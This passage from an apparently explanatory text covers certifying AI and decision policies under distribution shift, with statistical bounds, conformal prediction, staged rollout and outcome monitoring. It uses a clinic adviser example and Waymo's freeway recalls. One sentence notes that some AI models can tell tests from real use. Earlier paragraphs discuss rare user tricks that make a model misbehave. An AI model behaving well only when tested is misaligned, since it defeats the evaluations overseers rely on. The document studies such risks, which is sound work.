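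Forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a typical factor of at least 3,000. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that relying on ten queries makes the forecasts sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. They don't provide uncertainty estimates, so a developer can't tell which forecasts are bad.

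The forecasts also assume that queries after deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the test already shows how the extreme tail behaves. Suppose one user in 10,000 knows a trick that always makes the model misbehave. A test of 900 queries would miss the trick 91% of the time, and the other queries would give no hint of it. Among 90,000 queries after deployment, about nine would make the model misbehave this way.

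Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific answer, which is quick to compute but leaves out other harmful answers. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer to each query, then apply extreme-value theory to predict the risk from new queries. This improves the forecast's inputs, but the forecast still depends on how far the pattern continues. A high forecast is a good reason to delay a release and investigate, but a low one can't support a certificate because nobody has bounded the probability that it is wrong.

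## Judging whether the certificate holds in use

A test of 1,000 patients supports a claim about similar patients who follow the same policy's advice. Once the adviser goes into general use, the patients, their responses or the policy may change. The 0.761 bound can then be false even if the clinic ran the test perfectly.

### How use can differ from the test

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations or responses in the sample and those encountered in use. The simplest kind is a situation missing from the sample. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded, impassable stretch of a 40 mph road in April 2026. Similarly, Waymo says its current cities get no appreciable snowfall, so neither its crash record nor the human one covers driving in snow.

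Responses can also change while the cases stay the same. Suppose a quarter of the adviser's recommendations are for one antibiotic, and resistant bacteria cut its success rate from 80% to 40%. The adviser's value falls from 0.8 to 0.7, although its patients look just like those in the test.

The vendor may change the policy itself. It might retrain the adviser to catch more heart attacks, and the new version might send home more patients with pneumonia.

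Some effects appear only when many people follow the same advice. Suppose a navigation adviser sends drivers down a side road that takes 10 minutes, plus one minute for every 100 cars an hour. The main road always takes 30 minutes. In a test with 200 cars an hour, the side road takes 12 minutes, so every recommendation succeeds. If 3,000 cars an hour follow the advice, the side road takes 40 minutes and every recommendation fails.

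People may also adapt to a policy. Suppose the adviser gives urgent appointments to patients who report chest pain, and 80 of the 100 who report it each week need one. Once patients learn this, another 60 a week who don't need an urgent appointment report chest pain to be seen sooner, and only half of the urgent appointments go to people who need them. Researchers call this *performative prediction*, because using the policy changes the population it acts on. The test estimates the policy's value on the old population, but the clinic needs its value on the new one, and only general use can provide data from that population.

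Some AI models can tell tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test need not carry over.

### How far the value can move

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For scores between 0 and 1, it limits how far the value can move:

|value in use − value in the test population| ≤ total variation distance.

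Moving a share of the probability from one set of outcomes to another changes the average score by at most that share. The change is largest when scores of 1 become 0. A distance of 0.1 therefore lowers the 0.761 bound to 0.661.

The clinic can get a higher lower bound if it knows how the population changed. Suppose 10% of cases are of an untested kind and the other 90% are like those in the test. The untested cases score at least 0, so the value is at least 0.9 × 0.761, or 0.685. The general bound is lower because it allows for every case that disappeared having been a success. A clinic that needs a value of 0.75 can rely on the 0.761 bound only if untested cases make up less than about 1.4% of the total.

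*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate the total variation distance between two distributions without knowing their densities. A clinic can more easily count its patients from groups it didn't test. That count doesn't show whether patients in the tested groups still respond as before, so the clinic has to assume they do.

### Correcting for a known change in the mix

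If the test included every kind of case and only the proportions have changed, the clinic can reweight its old results. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 test patients were under 65, with a success rate of 85%, and the other 200 were older, with a success rate of 60%. The overall rate was 80%. The clinic now expects half of its patients to be 65 or older. If the success rate within each group stays the same, the adviser's value is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.725, which is below the original bound of 0.761, so that bound would be false for these patients.

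Each younger patient's result gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and each older patient's gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The average squared weight is 1.56, so the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to 640. Hoeffding's inequality also applies to averages with unequal weights, and here it gives a margin of 0.048, exactly the same as for 640 equally weighted cases. The new lower bound is 0.677. If older patients had made up only 2% of the test, the same correction would leave an effective sample size of about 78.

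Waymo makes a correction of this kind when it adjusts human crash rates to the parts of each city where its cars drive. Human drivers also crash more often late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Reweighting works only for characteristics recorded in both populations.

### Weighted conformal prediction

The bounds so far concern averages. *Conformal prediction* gives a range for the outcome of a single new case. The user fixes a prediction rule and measures its errors on separate *calibration* cases. For a 90% guarantee, the user finds the error size that about 90% of calibration cases don't exceed and extends the range that far on either side of the new prediction. If the new case comes from the same population, the range contains its outcome with probability at least 90%.

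The guarantee fails when the mix of cases in use differs from the mix in the calibration sample. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives an example with two groups, where a calibration sample with too many easy cases makes the errors look too small, so the ranges are too narrow. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the guarantee by weighting each calibration error by how much more common that kind of case is in use than in the sample. This method assumes that the weights are correct and that outcomes for a given kind of case haven't changed.

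One test used 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections and aimed for prediction ranges that contained 90% of outcomes. Unweighted ranges contained 90.2% when the mix of cases stayed the same, but only 82.2% after the researchers deliberately changed it. Weighting the data with the true weights brought coverage back to 90.8%, though coverage varied more from one random split of the data to another because weighting reduced the effective sample size.

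The 90% is an average over all the calibration samples the user might have drawn. Pournaderi (2026) points out in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that even without shift, about half of large calibration samples give ranges that miss more often than intended. A user who wants 95% confidence that a particular set of ranges misses at most 10% of outcomes therefore needs a margin. With 1,000 calibration cases and no shift, the margin is again 0.039, so the user must aim for a miss rate of 6.1%.

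When the population in use differs from the calibration population, the margin grows, but by less than the largest weight suggests. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and 1% of the population in use, so its members get a weight of about 21. Earlier methods that depend on the largest weight would treat 10,000 calibration cases as about 480. Pournaderi proves that, for a 5% miss rate, the margin depends on the average weight among the 5% of future cases with the highest weights, apart from smaller terms. That average is 5.2 in the example, so the same sample counts as about 1,900 cases.

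Wrong weights weaken the guarantee. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) uses conformal ranges to predict a new policy's results from an old policy's records, and proves that wrong weights reduce the guaranteed coverage by at most half the average error in the weights. The same formula applies when the mix of patients changes. If the clinic weights its data for 50% older patients and the true share is 60%, the average error is 0.2, so a 90% guarantee falls to 80%.

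The standard method also assumes that the new mix doesn't depend on the calibration sample. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses an extension to *feedback covariate shift*, where the new mix does depend on that sample. This happens, for example, when a laboratory uses its earlier results to choose the next experiments.

When a population drifts slowly in an unknown way, the user can give recent cases more weight. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that the loss of coverage is then at most a weighted sum of total variation distances between old and new cases. Recent cases should be closer to the new ones, so giving them more weight keeps the sum small. But *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that the results become very variable when the effective sample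 size is small. If each case gets 99% of the weight of the one after it, 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of only about 199. The user also has to assume that the drift is slow, since nobody can measure these distances directly.

### Why old data can't bound an unknown change

Suppose two clinics have identical test data. At the first, nothing changes after the test and the adviser's value stays at 0.8. At the second, a new strain of bacteria arrives the next day and every recommendation fails, so the value drops to 0. As with the unseen disasters earlier, the test data don't distinguish the two situations, so a procedure that is valid at the second clinic must report 0 at least 95% of the time at both. A larger test doesn't help, because it only measures the period before the change more precisely.

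A useful bound therefore needs an assumption about what can change, such as a maximum share of new cases or a maximum rate of drift. Looking at new patients before their outcomes are known can reveal a change in the mix of patients, but not the new bacteria if the patients look the same as before.

### Waymo's cars on freeways

Waymo's record of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers covers only surface streets. Its human benchmark excludes freeways, and the company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The independent IIHS analysis also left out freeways. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had nevertheless extended its service to freeways in five of its 13 operating areas.

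NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down near them. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. In late July, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that the cars would return to Bay Area freeways within days.

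The incidents started again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets but kept operating on California's surface streets.

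The ban doesn't contradict the crash record, because the record never covered freeways. The regulator was concerned about cars entering places where people were working, and a crash comparison might have missed this even if it had included freeways. Waymo says none of the eleven autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, so a score based on crashes would count them all as successes.

The June update did not eliminate the problem. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department as saying the November incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The update may still have made such errors less frequent, but measuring that requires the number of closures the cars handled correctly as well as the number of incidents. To show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly enter at most one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without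 an error.

### Setting limits and an expiry date

A certificate should state when it stops applying. The clinic's certificate might cover version 3.1 of the adviser, for adults whose family doctors refer them to this clinic, with at most a tenth of the region's patients following its advice. It could expire after a year, after any update, or once more than 1% of patients fall outside the tested groups. The 1% limit keeps the bound at 0.753, just above the 0.75 the clinic needs.

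The expiry date depends on how quickly conditions might change. If doctors can justify assuming that the adviser's value falls by at most 0.01 a month, the 0.761 bound stays above 0.70 for six months but above 0.75 for only one. They have to base this assumption on knowledge of the disease and the clinic, because they can't get it from the original test.

Stating the conditions also lets others repeat the test under them and confirm or defeat the certificate, as Levy and Perl intend. A failed repeat is a good reason to suspend a certificate, but it doesn't prove that the policy is bad, because a policy slightly above the threshold can often fail by chance, as it can in a first test.

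### Testing updates and introducing them in stages

The safest response to an update is to test the new version from the beginning. An easier check is possible when the two versions usually agree. If they make different recommendations in at most a share d of cases, their values differ by at most d, because the same recommendation for the same patient has the same expected outcome.

Suppose the clinic runs both versions on 1,000 fresh cases and the versions disagree on 20. Nobody has to follow either recommendation. If each bound gets half of the 5% error rate, the old version's value is at least 0.757 and the disagreement rate is at most 3.1%, so the new version's value is at least 0.726. This works for a single decision by a policy that always gives the same answer to the same case. For a series of decisions, the clinic must count how many series contain any disagreement, because an early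 difference can change everything that follows.

The check can show that an update did little harm, but not that it fixed a problem. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes a software update for cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA is investigating whether the update failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. Waymo's mileage has grown a lot, so a higher count of violations doesn't show that the rate per mile rose. Testing how the updated cars respond to stopped school buses would directly address whether the update worked.

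Introducing a policy in stages limits how many people an unexpected failure can harm. California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* describes testing with a safety driver, then driverless testing, then deployment. Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase. If those miles produce no injury crashes, the 95% upper bound on the injury crash rate is 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. A phase this short can reveal frequent failures but can't show that the cars are as safe as human drivers. The rules also require a structured safety case, which can include other evidence.

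A stage has to concentrate users in one place to reveal crowd effects. If 1,000 drivers in one town follow the navigation adviser each hour, the side road takes 20 minutes instead of 12, so the verifier can tell that it will get slower as more drivers join. The same 1,000 drivers spread over 100 towns would hardly affect any road. But all the drivers in a town share the same traffic, so each town counts as only one observation for a strict bound.

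### Monitoring outcomes

The clinic can detect some declines by continuing to sample outcomes. It should choose patients at random and follow up every one, because those who volunteer their results may not be typical. The adviser shouldn't be able to tell which patients are in the sample. The sampled outcomes come from actual use, so they reflect new kinds of patient, changed responses and people's adaptation to the policy.

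*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) monitors performance with confidence sequences, which stay valid however often one checks them. The method raises an alarm only if performance gets significantly worse, so a harmless change in the mix of cases doesn't trigger one.

The betting game described earlier gives a simple version. Suppose the clinic wants an alarm when the adviser's value drops below 0.75. The bettor wagers that scores will average less than 0.75, and the alarm sounds when the bettor's wealth reaches 20 times its starting amount. If the value never drops below 0.75, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the clinic monitors.

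The table shows roughly how many outcomes it takes, on average, to trigger the alarm. The figures apply when monitoring starts just as the value drops and the bettor uses the best stake.

| Value drops to | Outcomes needed for an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 21 |
| 0.65 | 120 |
| 0.70 | 470 |
| 0.74 | 11,300 |

A long good record can delay the alarm. If the adviser succeeds in 80% of 2,000 cases and then drops to 65%, it takes 1,000 more cases just to bring the overall average down to 75%. The clinic can avoid this delay by starting a new game each month, but each game adds a chance of a false alarm. To keep the total chance over a year at 5%, the clinic has to run each game at a twelfth of that rate, which raises the 120 outcomes in the table to about 220.

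Waiting for outcomes causes a further delay. Suppose the clinic treats 100 patients a week and measures every patient's recovery after 30 days. If the value drops from 0.80 to 0.65 just as a game starts, the 120 outcomes arrive after about five and a half weeks. By then the clinic will have treated about 550 patients since the drop, with roughly 80 more failures than at the old value. With one-year outcomes, it would have treated about 5,300. A 30-day proxy or a check on the mix of patients can give an earlier warning, though either may miss a change that affects only later outcomes.

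Rare failures are much harder to monitor. Suppose the risk that a recommendation kills a patient rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. A betting monitor with a 5% false alarm rate would need about 21,000 cases on average to detect the rise, which would take the clinic about four years. About two patients would have died by then. Sharing records with other clinics that use the same version would shorten the wait but not reduce the number of deaths needed to trigger the alarm. If even one such death is unacceptable, the clinic needs a safeguard that acts before anyone follows the recommendation, such as the dose check described earlier.
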